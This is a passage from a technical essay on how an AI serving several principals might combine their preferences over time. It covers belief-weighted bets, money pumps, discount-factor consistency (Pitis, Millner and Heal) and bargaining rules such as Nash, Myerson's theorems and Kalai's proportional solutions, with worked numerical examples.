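Suppose the contract lets either of them restore equal weights after seeing the cake. Whoever is about to get nothing, Bob if the cake is red or Alice if it is green, will reset the weights to get half. The robot therefore always splits the cake, and both are back at 20. Each might have wanted this right as a protection, but it leaves each of them 7 worse off. Principals who put off all bargaining until they see the cake also lose 7 for the same reason.

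If only Bob has the right to reset, he uses it when the cake is red and keeps the whole cake when it is green. He expects 29 by his own beliefs, while Alice expects 18 by hers, so she would do better to insist on a plain split. A fee for resets helps only if it is at least 20, the amount Bob gains by taking back a lost bet.

Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals remain willing to uphold the contract once its bets are settled. A loser with no right to reset may still get the same result by threatening to leave.

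### The bookmaker

Forbidding the AI to bet doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose the AI always splits the cake and a unit of money is worth 1 to both Alice and Bob. A bookmaker offers to give Alice another half if the cake is red, provided she gives him her half if it is green. This wager raises her expected value from 20 to 27, so she will pay up to 7 for it. Bob will pay up to 7 for the opposite wager.

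If the bookmaker charges Alice and Bob 6 each, he collects 12 and bears no risk, because he only has to move half a cake from the loser to the winner. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with 24 and Bob with −6, whereas they would have had 30 and 0 if the robot had settled the bet itself. Each is 6 worse off than under the robot's bet, whatever the colour.

The bookmaker can also deal with the robot directly. Suppose its weights stay at 0.5 each and it judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. He offers a binding contract to divide the cake by colour. The contract scores 27 and a split scores 20, so the robot will pay up to 7 from the joint account. The cake arrives and is red. Under the contract Alice gets all of it, which now scores 15, while a split would still score 20, so the robot will pay up to 5 to cancel. It then splits the cake, as it would have done without the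 contract, and the account has lost up to 12 units.

This is a money pump against an AI whose weights never changed. If the weights follow Critch and Russell's rule instead, the robot honours the bet without a contract. Once the cake turns out to be red and Alice's weight rises to 0.9, giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot won't pay the bookmaker to cancel the bet.

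### Shading a forecast

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs. A real system would probably have to rely on what the principals report, and they can gain by lying. Suppose Bob reports honestly and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, so the robot splits the cake. Alice expects 29 under her real beliefs, and Bob expects 18 under his. If they both make Alice's claim, the weights don't change and each gets 20.

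| | Bob reports honestly | Bob claims 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice claims 50 percent | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by hiding some confidence, whatever the other does, but if both hide some, the bet disappears.

Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that settling even honest bets is wasteful if the AI is better informed than its principals. If the robot has already seen a red cake in the shop window, the 27 that Bob expects is imaginary. Pitis would rather bring the principals' beliefs together first. A principal who gave zero probability to something that then happens fares even worse, because its weight is multiplied by zero and never recovers.

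### Work and play

Pitis writes about patience. His main example is one person who procrastinates, but he means it to cover an AI with several principals too, and that version is easier to follow. At each step the AI can work or play. The play principal gets 0.5 for each step of play and has a discount factor of 0.5, so a benefit counts half as much for each step of delay. The work principal gets 0.3 for each step of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The AI adds the two totals with equal weights.

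| Plan | Play principal | Work principal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan, which scores 3.20, is to play once and then work. The AI plays on the first day, planning to work from the second. But if it uses equal weights afresh on the second day, the same table applies, and the best plan is again to play once and then work. It puts off work every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

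Pitis proves that the problem is general. No method of combining the principals' preferences can meet all of his conditions if the AI's preferences depend only on its present situation and not on its history. The AI and its principals must all maximize expected utility, and none of them may reverse a plan without new information. The AI must be indifferent between two prospects whenever all its principals are. Every principal must have some influence, and the method must work for any combination of preferences.

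The core of the proof compares two ways of calculating the same thing. Take two plans that differ only from tomorrow on, and let D_A and D_B be the difference, as seen tomorrow, that the choice between them makes to A and to B. Today the AI values that difference at

w_A·γ_A·D_A + w_B·γ_B·D_B

where γ_A and γ_B are the principals' discount factors. If tomorrow's AI uses the same weights and today's AI agrees with it, the value must also be

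γ·(w_A·D_A + w_B·D_B)

where γ is the discount factor of the AI itself. D_A and D_B can be anything, so the two expressions match only if γ_A and γ_B both equal γ. Principals who differ in patience make that impossible.

The conflict disappears if tomorrow's weights are w_A·γ_A and w_B·γ_B, as in the first expression. In the example, the weights on the second day become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the AI starts working as planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each principal. Pitis leaves open which discount factor the AI itself should have, and regards that as a question of values.

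### The calendar date

Jackson and Yariv proved that any efficient way of combining different discount factors is time inconsistent unless it makes someone a dictator, which seems to rule this remedy out. They illustrate the result with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8 and who maximize the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare a total utility of 20 with 19.5 and take the 10. If both dates are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. When the earlier date arrives, they change their minds and take the 10.

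Giving the couple the average of their discount factors would make them consistent, but it can reject a change that both partners want. Jackson and Yariv show this with discount factors of 0 and 1. Suppose the couple can have 1 unit more on the first day, 6 less on the second and 6 more on the third. The partner with factor 0 cares only about the first day and gains 1. The partner with factor 1 counts all days equally and also gains 1. With the average factor of 0.5, however, the change is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the couple would turn it down.

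Majority voting can also leave an AI open to exploitation. Jackson and Yariv prove that if no majority shares the same discount factor, majority votes on plans can form a cycle. An AI that followed such votes would have cyclic preferences, like the professor's among the three contracts, and the dean could charge it for each switch.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, found the way out by separating time consistency from two properties that are easy to confuse with it:

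- Time invariance means that the ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on the calendar date.
- Stationarity means that a ranking made on a single day stays the same if every option is put off by the same amount of time.

Any two of the three properties imply the third. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance, so their group loses consistency. Millner and Heal give up invariance instead. They prove that a weighted sum is time consistent exactly when each member's weight, t steps after the start, is proportional to the member's starting weight times their discount factor to the power t. Pitis derives the same weights. With these weights, Constantine and Patience would begin the second day with a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8, compare 13 with 13.35, and wait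 as they had planned.

This also changes how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory results. Their 60 subjects chose payments for groups of three people with assigned discount factors. In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 either way. An early payment was worth 105 to each of the first two, while a larger, later payment was worth 32 and 144 to them. Delaying both payments by one period changed these values to 21 and 95 for the early payment and 6 and 130 for the later one. More than a third of the subjects chose the early payment in the first case and the later payment in the second.

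Millner and Heal object that every choice in the experiment was a single decision between fixed streams of payments. Nobody chose a stream, saw the first instalment paid, and then had the chance to reconsider, which is what a test of time consistency requires. The results are strong evidence against stationarity, but a perfectly consistent planner who weighs the members equally on the first day would violate stationarity too. So the finding that fewer than two percent of subjects were time consistent is weak evidence of how often people go back on their plans. Millner and Heal also cite work by Adams and colleagues (2014) on household spending, whose results fit weights that shift with the date much better than a single discount factor for the whole household.

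### Both rules at once

Neither Critch and Russell nor Pitis combine the two adjustments, but the combination follows from the original objective. At the start, the AI ranks policies by w_A times the discounted total that A expects, plus the same for B. By step t, the benefits already received no longer depend on what the AI does, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains of A's part is w_A, times the probability A gave to the observations so far, times γ_A raised to the power t, times what A now expects from the future. The first three factors make up A's current weight:

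current weight ∝ starting weight × (discount factor)^t × probability of the observations

Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and B of 0.5, and they start with equal weights. After one step, the AI observes an event that A had given a 20 percent chance and B a 60 percent chance. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.375 and 0.625, so B gains weight despite being less patient because its forecast was better.

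An AI that follows this rule pursues the same objective throughout, although its current weights change. The landlord and the dealer therefore can't charge it for reversing an earlier choice. The principals can't choose when the weights change, because the weights depend only on time and on what the AI observes. Anyone who has the starting numbers and the record of observations can check the weights.

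The starting numbers can be false, though, and a principal can misreport its discount factor as easily as its beliefs. If the play principal claims a discount factor of 0.9, a step of play seems to be worth more than a step of work at every date, so the AI plays forever. The play principal's true total is then 1.0 instead of 0.5. Pitis lists finding better ways to measure discount factors as future work.

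### Resets as a timing game

The play principal can get the same 1.0 honestly if the contract lets it restore equal weights whenever it likes. Each reset turns a step of work into a step of play, so the play principal asks for one at every step. The work principal gets nothing, although it was due 2.7 under the original plan.

Limiting the number of resets limits the damage. Valued from the first day, the play principal gains 0.25 from one reset on the second day and the work principal loses 0.27, which is close to a pure transfer. A second reset on the following day adds 0.125 to the gain and 0.243 to the loss, and a third adds 0.063 and 0.219. The play principal gains less each time because it hardly cares about later days, while the work principal's loss from each reset shrinks slowly.

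The right to reset is valuable even if nobody uses it. From the second day on, endless play is worth 1.0 to the play principal, and endless work is worth 3.0 to the work principal. If they can pay each other, the work principal should buy the right at any price up to 3.0, and the play principal should refuse anything below 1.0. Someone could also profit by selling the AI a contract that forces it to keep to its plan. On the first day, an AI that foresees the resets expects a score of 1.0 instead of 3.2, so it would give up as much as 2.2 for such a contract.

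Millner and Heal give an example of how a reset affects people who save. A planner divides an inheritance equally between twins, Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. Ten years later, the planner returns and finds that Ada has spent far more than Bertha. A planner with time-invariant preferences ignores the past and divides what is left equally again, so part of Bertha's savings goes to Ada.

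Suppose each twin started with 100, and Ada has 10 left and Bertha 70. The planner's reset leaves both with 40. If Bertha had expected it, she would have had good reason to spend more beforehand, because each extra unit she spent would have reduced her balance after the reset by only half a unit. Both twins would then rush to spend their balances, however patient they were.

Millner and Heal think most people would side with Bertha, and they show why by describing the consistent rule another way. Shrinking the impatient person's weight over time leads to the same decisions as keeping the weights constant and applying them to each person's whole lifetime, including what she has already enjoyed, so Ada's weight falls because she has already had much of her share.

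### The first agreement rules for ever

The drawback of full consistency is that the principals' first agreement decides everything that follows. In the work-and-play example, the play principal's weight falls to 0.3 percent after ten steps. Much smaller differences in patience have the same effect over a long enough period. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 and equal starting weights, the less patient principal's weight falls to 37 percent after 50 steps and 11 percent after 200. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reviews economic models in which the same thing happens to private consumption. However small the difference in patience, the most patient person's share of consumption tends towards 100 percent, and in Pareto-optimal allocations the others, in Pakhnin's words, "eventually starve to death".

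On the first day this is what the impatient principal wants, because it gets its benefits early in return. It becomes harder to accept if other people are in charge by the time the principal has to keep its side of the bargain. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that discovers oil, where each generation decides how much to pump. They expect such a country to weigh its citizens' opinions afresh each time, since earlier and later generations have no say in the decision. A company or a state that shares an AI falls between the two cases, because it remains the same party to the contract while its managers or ministers change. The new ones may see no reason to honour a bargain whose benefits their predecessors enjoyed.

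The rule also doesn't account for principals' honest reasons for revising weights. If company A drops its frozen food or company B doubles in size, the weights change only through the probability that each company had assigned to that event.

Pitis accepts that this is a strong case against deciding the distant future by consistency alone, writing that "our current generation should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". But he finds no easy replacement. Giving every future generation a positive weight in the first agreement doesn't help. If there are infinitely many generations with bounded utilities, a finite number of early ones still settles the outcome. Choosing the best unchanging policy makes the AI work at every step, which scores 3.0 but gives up the first day's play, even though that play would have harmed no later decision-maker.

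Pakhnin reports another approach, by Drugeon and Wigniolle, in which a planner keeps equal weights forever and plans around its own future choices. If the members differ only in patience, each consumes the same amount as the others at every date, and their discount factors affect only how much the group saves. Nobody starves, but patient and impatient members can no longer gain by trading early consumption for late.

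### Resets on fixed dates, and weights that fade

Pitis proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, the AI follows the consistent rule for N steps, then returns to the starting weights and begins again. The first decision-maker loses little from the restart because, with discounting, distant steps matter little to them. An AI that plays once and then works for 30 steps has already done better than one that always works, whatever happens later.

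In the work-and-play example, the AI plays once at the beginning of each period. By the first day's standards, the total is 1.00 with a reset at every step, 2.09 with one every two steps, 2.78 every five, 3.04 every ten and 3.19 every 30, compared with 3.20 for the full plan. With a reset every ten steps, the play principal gains almost nothing by those standards and the work principal loses 0.16. Once the tenth step has passed, though, the reset gives the play principal 0.5, so whoever represents it then will welcome the reset.

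If resets happen on fixed dates, the principals can't choose when to reset, but outsiders know when the weights will jump. For goods due on any given future date, a reset always moves the weights towards the less patient principal, so these resets alone can't produce the landlord's round trip. The pair of trades in Pettigrew's proof still works, because it needs only one change of weights, and a trader who knows the date can make the first trade just before the reset and the second just after it.

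The other compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting and prefers, lets old weights fade. At each step, the AI computes the weight that the consistent rule requires and averages it with a fresh starting weight:

new weight = η × (weight under the consistent rule) + (1 − η) × (fresh weight)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI's past weights affect its current ones. At η = 1 the AI is fully consistent, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at every step. Nobody chooses a date for changing the weights, and they jump only if the fresh weights do.

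However, the fading has to be slow. If the AI's own discount factor is 0.9, the formula makes it play once and then work forever when η is above 0.9. When η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for more than one step before it starts working for good, and when η is below 0.6, it never starts working.

Pitis tests the method on a version of the example in which the principals' wishes change. Over the first ten steps, the desire for constant play gives way to a desire for occasional play. This new desire has a discount factor of 0.9 and values play at 0.5, but only if the AI hasn't played recently. He computes the AI's best behaviour for several values of η, and what that behaviour is worth by the standards of the first day.

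| η | What the AI does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
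| 1.00 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first decision-maker gives up 3 percent of the best possible value, and the new wish for occasional play takes effect after 15 steps. At 0.98, the loss is less than 0.1 percent, but the AI doesn't provide any occasional play until about 40 steps after the principals start wanting it.

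## Weights bargained afresh whenever circumstances change

A rule fixed at the start covers only the events that the principals thought of when they wrote it. If something else happens, they will probably meet and bargain again, and the AI's new weights will come out of that meeting. Economists often predict the result with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It is the outcome with the largest product of gains,

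(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are what the principals get from a deal, and d_A and d_B are what they get if the talks fail. Together, d_A and d_B form the disagreement point. A small change raises the product if one principal's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks.

Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. Principals in identical positions must get the same. Measuring someone's utility in different units must not affect the outcome. Finally, removing options that the principals would have rejected anyway must not change their choice, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. A more practical reason to expect this result is that several models of haggling between impatient players lead to the same outcome, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes.

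The Nash solution also implies a set of weights. The outcome it picks maximizes a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. If A gains 10 and B gains 5, the weights are one third for A and two thirds for B. Each new round of bargaining therefore revises the AI's objective.

### Before or after the toss

In an invented example, A and B each get 0 if they fail to agree, and a fair coin will decide what their AI can do for them. After heads, it can reach any outcome with

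u_A/20 + u_B/10 ≤ 1

so it could give A as much as 20, B as much as 10, or something in between. After tails, A and B swap places.

If they bargain after the toss, the Nash solution gives each principal half of its own maximum. A gets 10 and B gets 5 after heads, and the reverse after tails, so each expects 7.5. If they bargain before the toss, they can agree that A takes everything after heads and B takes everything after tails. Each then expects 10, and no other plan gives a larger product of expected payoffs. A and B agree about the odds, unlike Alice and Bob with their cake. They gain because the AI always serves whichever principal it can help more.

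However, this deal is hard to keep. Suppose the coin lands heads, so that A has 20 and B has nothing. If B can reopen bargaining, the Nash solution gives B 5 and reduces A to 10, which changes the AI's weights from one half each to one third for A and two thirds for B. A would do the same after tails, so both would again average 7.5. If each unit paid from the joint account lowers each principal's payoff by 1, they would pay an outsider up to 2.5 for a contract that rules out renegotiation.

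An AI with fixed equal weights gives the same answer at both times. After heads, the largest sum is 20, which all goes to A, and after tails it all goes to B. Before the toss, the AI compares plans of the form "x after heads, y after tails", and the score of such a plan is

w·(½x + ½y) = ½(w·x) + ½(w·y)

The first term depends only on x and the second only on y, so the best plan combines the best choice after heads with the best choice after tails. Learning how the coin landed gives the AI no reason to change either choice. The weights don't have to be equal, since the AI makes the same plan whenever A's weight is between one third and two thirds. B will still be unhappy after heads, but the AI's objective provides no reason to renegotiate.

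### Paying for another toss

The Nash solution can also require a coin toss, as when an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people (Peitler 2024, *Rational Bargaining*). It ranks the toss strictly above giving the item to either person. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two allocations, and an average can't be higher than both.

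Suppose the item is worth 10 to each principal, and a shared AI recalculates the Nash solution after the coin has landed in A's favour. The gains are now 10 and 0, so their product is zero. Another toss would give each principal an expected gain of 5. If an outsider charges 4 from the joint account for a new toss, the product is (5 − 4) × (5 − 4) = 1, which is more than zero, so the AI pays. It will pay again when the second coin lands. After three extra tosses, each principal has lost 12 for a chance at an item worth 10, whereas an AI with fixed weights would never pay for a toss.

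Peitler thinks people like coin tosses for reasons that don't justify a real preference for randomness. Losing a public toss may hurt less than being refused directly. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. These are reasons to toss once and accept the result, so they don't support the AI's second purchase. Arbitrators also seem to manage without splitting the difference, since Peitler cites an American Arbitration Association report that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 percent of cases.

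### When one principal would rather wait

In the coin example, both principals would like to bargain early if they could rely on the deal, but this isn't true in every case. Suppose tails means that u_A/20 + u_B/10 ≤ 1, while heads removes the conflict, so the AI can give both principals 10 at the same time.

If they wait until after the toss to bargain, the Nash solution gives each of them 10 after heads, and gives A 10 and B 5 after tails. On average, A gets 10 and B gets 7.5. If they bargain before the toss, the solution still gives each of them 10 after heads, but it gives A 15 and B 2.5 after tails, so A averages 12.5 and B averages 6.25. A therefore wants to bargain now and B wants to wait.

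The difference arises because the same trade takes a smaller percentage of B's gain before the toss than after tails. After tails, raising A's gain from 10 to 11 lowers B's from 5 to 4.5, so A gains 10 percent and B loses 10 percent. Before the toss, B's average gain is 7.5, because it still includes the better result from heads. Raising A's average from 10 to 11 is again a 10 percent increase, but B loses only half a unit out of 7.5, or about 7 percent. A can therefore push for more until the percentages match.

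Both dates are efficient, since the late averages of 10 and 7.5 also lie on the frontier. A and B therefore contest the date only because it changes how much each of them gets. The right to call the meeting is worth 2.5 to A and 1.25 to B.

*Preemption or Wait and See?* studies a related choice, in which two parties will share a surplus and each can commit to a demand before anyone knows its size. The paper finds that committing early is the best choice whatever the other party does, if the uncertainty is small enough. When the uncertainty is larger, the result depends on the odds and on how much the parties dislike risk. Early demands can also leave both parties with nothing if the surplus turns out too small to meet them.

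### Myerson's two theorems

The economist Roger Myerson asked which rules avoid such conflicts over timing. Let f(S) be the outcome that a rule picks when the possible outcomes form the set S. If the principals will face S with probability p and T otherwise, then those who plan ahead can choose from pS + (1 − p)T, the set of expected utilities that their plans can reach. A rule is linear if

f(pS + (1 − p)T) = p·f(S) + (1 − p)·f(T)

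and concave if the left side is at least as large as the right side for every principal. Linearity means that nobody cares whether the group decides early or late. Concavity means that nobody loses by deciding early, though some may gain.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about rules that choose from sets without dents, where the principals can always settle for less:

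1. If a rule is linear and Pareto-optimal, it must be utilitarian.
2. If a rule is concave, Pareto-optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

A utilitarian rule maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with fixed weights. An egalitarian rule gives the principals equal gains on a fixed scale. That scale may favour one of them, because neither theorem requires the rule to treat everyone alike.

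| Rule | Mirror-image options, decided late | The same, decided early | Conflict only after tails, decided late | The same, decided early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 7.5 and 7.5 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 7.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| Equal weights | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 15 and 5 | 15 and 5 |
| Equal gains | 6.7 and 6.7 | 10 and 10 | 8.3 and 8.3 | 8.3 and 8.3 |

The Nash solution meets two of the conditions in the second theorem, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it can't be concave. B's drop from 7.5 to 6.25 is an example of this failure of concavity.

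A concave rule makes principals want to sign early, but only a linear rule also gives the same answer when applied again later, so concavity offers limited protection against reopening the deal. Under the equal-gains rule with mirror-image options, each principal expects 10 from signing before the toss and 6.7 from waiting. If the coin lands heads, A has 20 and B has nothing, but applying the rule again would give each of them 6.7. B has more to gain from reopening the deal than under the Nash solution.

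Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) returned to the first theorem for two principals. Myerson's proof needs only a weak form of Pareto optimality, which rules out an outcome if another would be better for everyone. Bachi and Rachmilevitch showed that the rules satisfying this condition and linearity are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way. Ties are not rare. With A's weight at one third, every efficient outcome after heads has the same score, so a contract that specifies only the weights would leave the whole division undecided.

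The Perles–Maschler solution is another compromise for two principals. Under it, agreeing early leaves neither worse off, and *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) lists it among the rules that do not depend on the units of utility. When the principals conflict only on tails, it gives A 10 and B 7.5 on either date, so neither has a reason to hurry or delay. By Myerson's second theorem, it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also can't prevent a loser from reopening the deal, because it gives the same numbers as the Nash solution when the options are mirror images.

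The Nash solution does better when the options are certain and only the disagreement point is in doubt. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, describes a family of "linear" rules for that situation, which includes both the egalitarian and the Nash solution. Suppose A and B know that the coin has landed heads, but the disagreement point is equally likely to be 0 each or 4 each. If they wait to find out, the Nash solution gives them 10 and 5 or 8 and 6, an average of 9 and 5.5. Bargaining now from the average of 2 each also gives 9 and 5.5. (Changes in what a principal could get by leaving raise further problems, to which a later section turns.)

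### The order of the issues

Principals who revise an AI's objective rarely settle everything in one meeting. They may agree on a warehouse lease in March and on the delivery fleet in June, and whoever sets the agenda may benefit from the order of these decisions.

Suppose the lease matters more to company A and, taken alone, allows any outcome with u_A/10 + u_B/2 ≤ 1. The fleet matters more to company B and, taken alone, allows any outcome with u_A/2 + u_B/10 ≤ 1. When both issues are open, the companies can also pay each other, so they can divide a total of 20 however they like. The Nash solution for both issues together gives each company 10.

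If they settle the lease first, the Nash solution gives A 5 and B 1. This agreement becomes the disagreement point for the second meeting, where they split the remaining 14 equally. A ends up with 12 and B with 8. If they settle the fleet first, A ends up with 8 and B with 12. Changing the order of the agenda moves 4 units from one company to the other, though the total stays at 20.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, proposed a condition that rules this out. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, writes it as

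μ(T, d) = μ(T, μ(S, d))

where μ is the bargaining rule, d is the disagreement point, and T includes every outcome in S. The left side solves the whole problem at once. The right side solves the smaller problem S first and uses its solution as the disagreement point for the rest. Kalai requires both to give the same result whatever smaller problem comes first.

Among rules that meet a few mild conditions, only the proportional ones pass this test. A proportional rule fixes a ratio in advance, such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1, and raises the principals' gains in that ratio until the AI can't raise them further. With a ratio of 1 to 1, the companies gain 1.7 each from the lease and another 8.3 each in the second meeting. They get 10 each in either order. A principal with an urgent issue can then ask to settle it first without giving the other reason to suspect a trick.

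Rachmilevitch's proof shows why no other rule works. It starts with the simplest problem, dividing a fixed total, which the rule does in some ratio. Dividing twice the total is the same as dividing the original total two times in a row, so the ratio can't depend on the size of the total. The next problem has no conflict, because one outcome is best for everybody, and the gains in that outcome have the same ratio. The rule picks that outcome. Any larger problem that includes these options can begin with the conflict-free part. The solution to that part becomes the disagreement point, so nobody will accept less later. The conflict-free part can be made large enough that its best outcome is on the frontier of the larger problem, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

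The step-by-step condition also keeps new options from making any principal worse off. Kalai's proportional rules guarantee this, but the Nash solution doesn't. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), both players get 0.7 under the Nash solution, but when the set of options grows, one gets 0.8 and the other only 0.65. If a shared AI's principals bargain afresh after every discovery, one of them may prefer that the AI not look for anything new.

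### Interim deals and agendas

Talks can also collapse while the principals wait for news. Suppose the companies have the same options as after heads, where A can get 20 or B can get 10, and a regulator may soon allow them to pay each other. If it does, they could divide 20 in any way. They would like an interim deal to fall back on.

Under the Nash solution, this deal affects the final one. If the regulator doesn't allow payments, a fallback of 4 each changes the result from 10 for A and 5 for B to 8 for A and 6 for B, so A objects. A fallback of 4 for A and 2 for B leaves that result unchanged, but if the regulator allows payments, it changes the result from 10 each to 11 for A and 9 for B, so B objects. No fallback that gives both A and B more than zero leaves the result unchanged in both cases, whereas any equal fallback does so under the equal-gains rule.

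Rachmilevitch proves that, given three mild conditions, only proportional rules always allow a neutral interim deal. The principals don't have to agree on how likely the regulator is to say yes. He also considers having them sign a separate contract for each possible ruling instead. Such contracts can be complicated and expensive, and they don't protect anyone if the talks collapse before the ruling arrives.

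Rachmilevitch's *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) recovers fixed weights by weakening Kalai's condition. Combined with several classical conditions, the weaker version singles out a utilitarian rule that never leaves a principal below its disagreement point. Replacing one efficiency condition with weak Pareto optimality also admits the egalitarian rule, but no others. The same two families appear in Myerson's second theorem, which starts from different assumptions.

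O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, treat the order of issues as part of the bargaining problem. Their examples are labour contracts that a firm and a union sign every year and profits that partners divide every quarter. An agenda in their model is a set of options that grows over time, and a solution is a path that gives the agreement at each moment. Their time-consistency condition requires that talks restarted from any agreement on the path continue along the same path. This is much weaker than Kalai's condition, because it applies to one given agenda instead of all possible ones.

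Only one solution meets this and four other conditions. At each moment, it divides the gains between the principals in the ratio at which the AI could trade one's utility for the other's. If taking 1 from B would let the AI give 2 to A, then A gains 2 for every 1 that B gains. If the principals instead apply the Nash solution to one small step after another, their path approaches this one as the step size shrinks.

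The result stays the same even if a principal's utility scale is stretched unevenly, as long as better outcomes still get higher numbers. The economist Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no rule for a single bargain between two people can have this property while being efficient, symmetric and definite. The agenda supplies the missing information, but someone has to set it. If the lease comes first, A still has the advantage, since the first exchange rate is five to one in its favour. O'Neill and colleagues mention other economists' work on how bargainers choose an agenda, most of which compares the efficiency of different orders.

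Bargaining over a surplus in small pieces can also lead to a proportional rule. Hu and Rocheteau (2020), as reported in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), divide a surplus into N parts and have the players bargain over one part per round. As N grows, the outcome approaches Kalai's proportional solution. This agrees with the path in O'Neill and colleagues' model when the exchange rate between utilities is constant, because the path is then a straight line. Dutta finds the procedure hard to reconcile with how people usually bargain. That objection seems fair for humans, but software could run ten thousand small rounds without much trouble.

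The order of negotiations also matters. *Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) studies one party that bargains with two others in turn. The total surplus is highest if that party deals with the stronger bargainer first, whether the two deals help or harm each other. If an operator negotiates a revision with each principal separately, a poor choice of order can therefore reduce the total value as well as change how it is divided.

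### The price of comparing utilities

Fixed weights and proportional rules both require someone to compare one principal's utility with another's. "Equal gains" is undefined until the contract states how much of A's utility counts as much as one unit of B's. The Nash solution does not need this comparison because it chooses the outcome with the largest product of the principals' gains. Doubling all of A's utilities doubles that product for every outcome, so the same outcome is still chosen.

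Comparing gains between principals gives them a reason to misreport those gains. After heads, the equal-gains rule gives A and B 6.7 each. If A reports all its gains at half their true value, the rule gives each of them a reported 5, and A's true gain is 10. Under equal weights, A would benefit from exaggerating instead. After tails, A's best outcome is worth 10 and B's is worth 20, so A gets nothing if it reports honestly and its full 10 if it triples its numbers. Neither misreport would change the outcome under the Nash solution.

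Whether utilities can be credibly compared depends on the principals. Peitler suggests using plain sums when utilities have an absolute meaning, for example when they express how much people would pay for an outcome. Two companies that care about profit come close to this. If they can also pay each other freely, even the Nash solution no longer has a timing problem in the coin example. Whoever wins the toss keeps the 20 and pays the loser 10, so both get 10 on either date, and the loser has nothing to gain from a new round. Families and governments can seldom express everything they care about in money.

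A ratio can also come from bargaining power. In Dutta's model, the players announce demands and incur a penalty for backing down. As the penalty becomes very large, players who can renegotiate settle on a proportional outcome, with a ratio that depends on their patience and on how heavily each is penalized for conceding. A group might therefore arrive at a ratio without anyone measuring welfare. But if backing down later becomes easier for one principal, the old ratio no longer reflects that principal's power, and the other has a reason to demand a new one.

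Relative utilitarianism appears to combine scale-free utilities with a weighted sum. It sets each principal's disagreement utility to 0 and its best possible outcome to 1, then maximizes the sum. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, shows that this rule follows if one replaces Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity. Peitler derives it from the idea that a group should neither gain nor lose by randomizing. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, shows that over a random series of future bargaining problems, it gives each person the highest expected utility of any rule that ignores the units of utility.

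Relative utilitarianism sets the weights anew for each problem, so it can satisfy only a weak form of linearity. By Myerson's first theorem, full linearity would force the weights to stay fixed. Suppose a coin toss determines the AI's options. After heads, it can give A 20 and B 0, A 12 and B 6, or A 0 and B 10. The rule divides A's numbers by 20 and B's by 10, so the middle option scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the others score 1. A therefore gets 12 and B gets 6. After tails, the options and the result are reversed, so each gets 9 on average.

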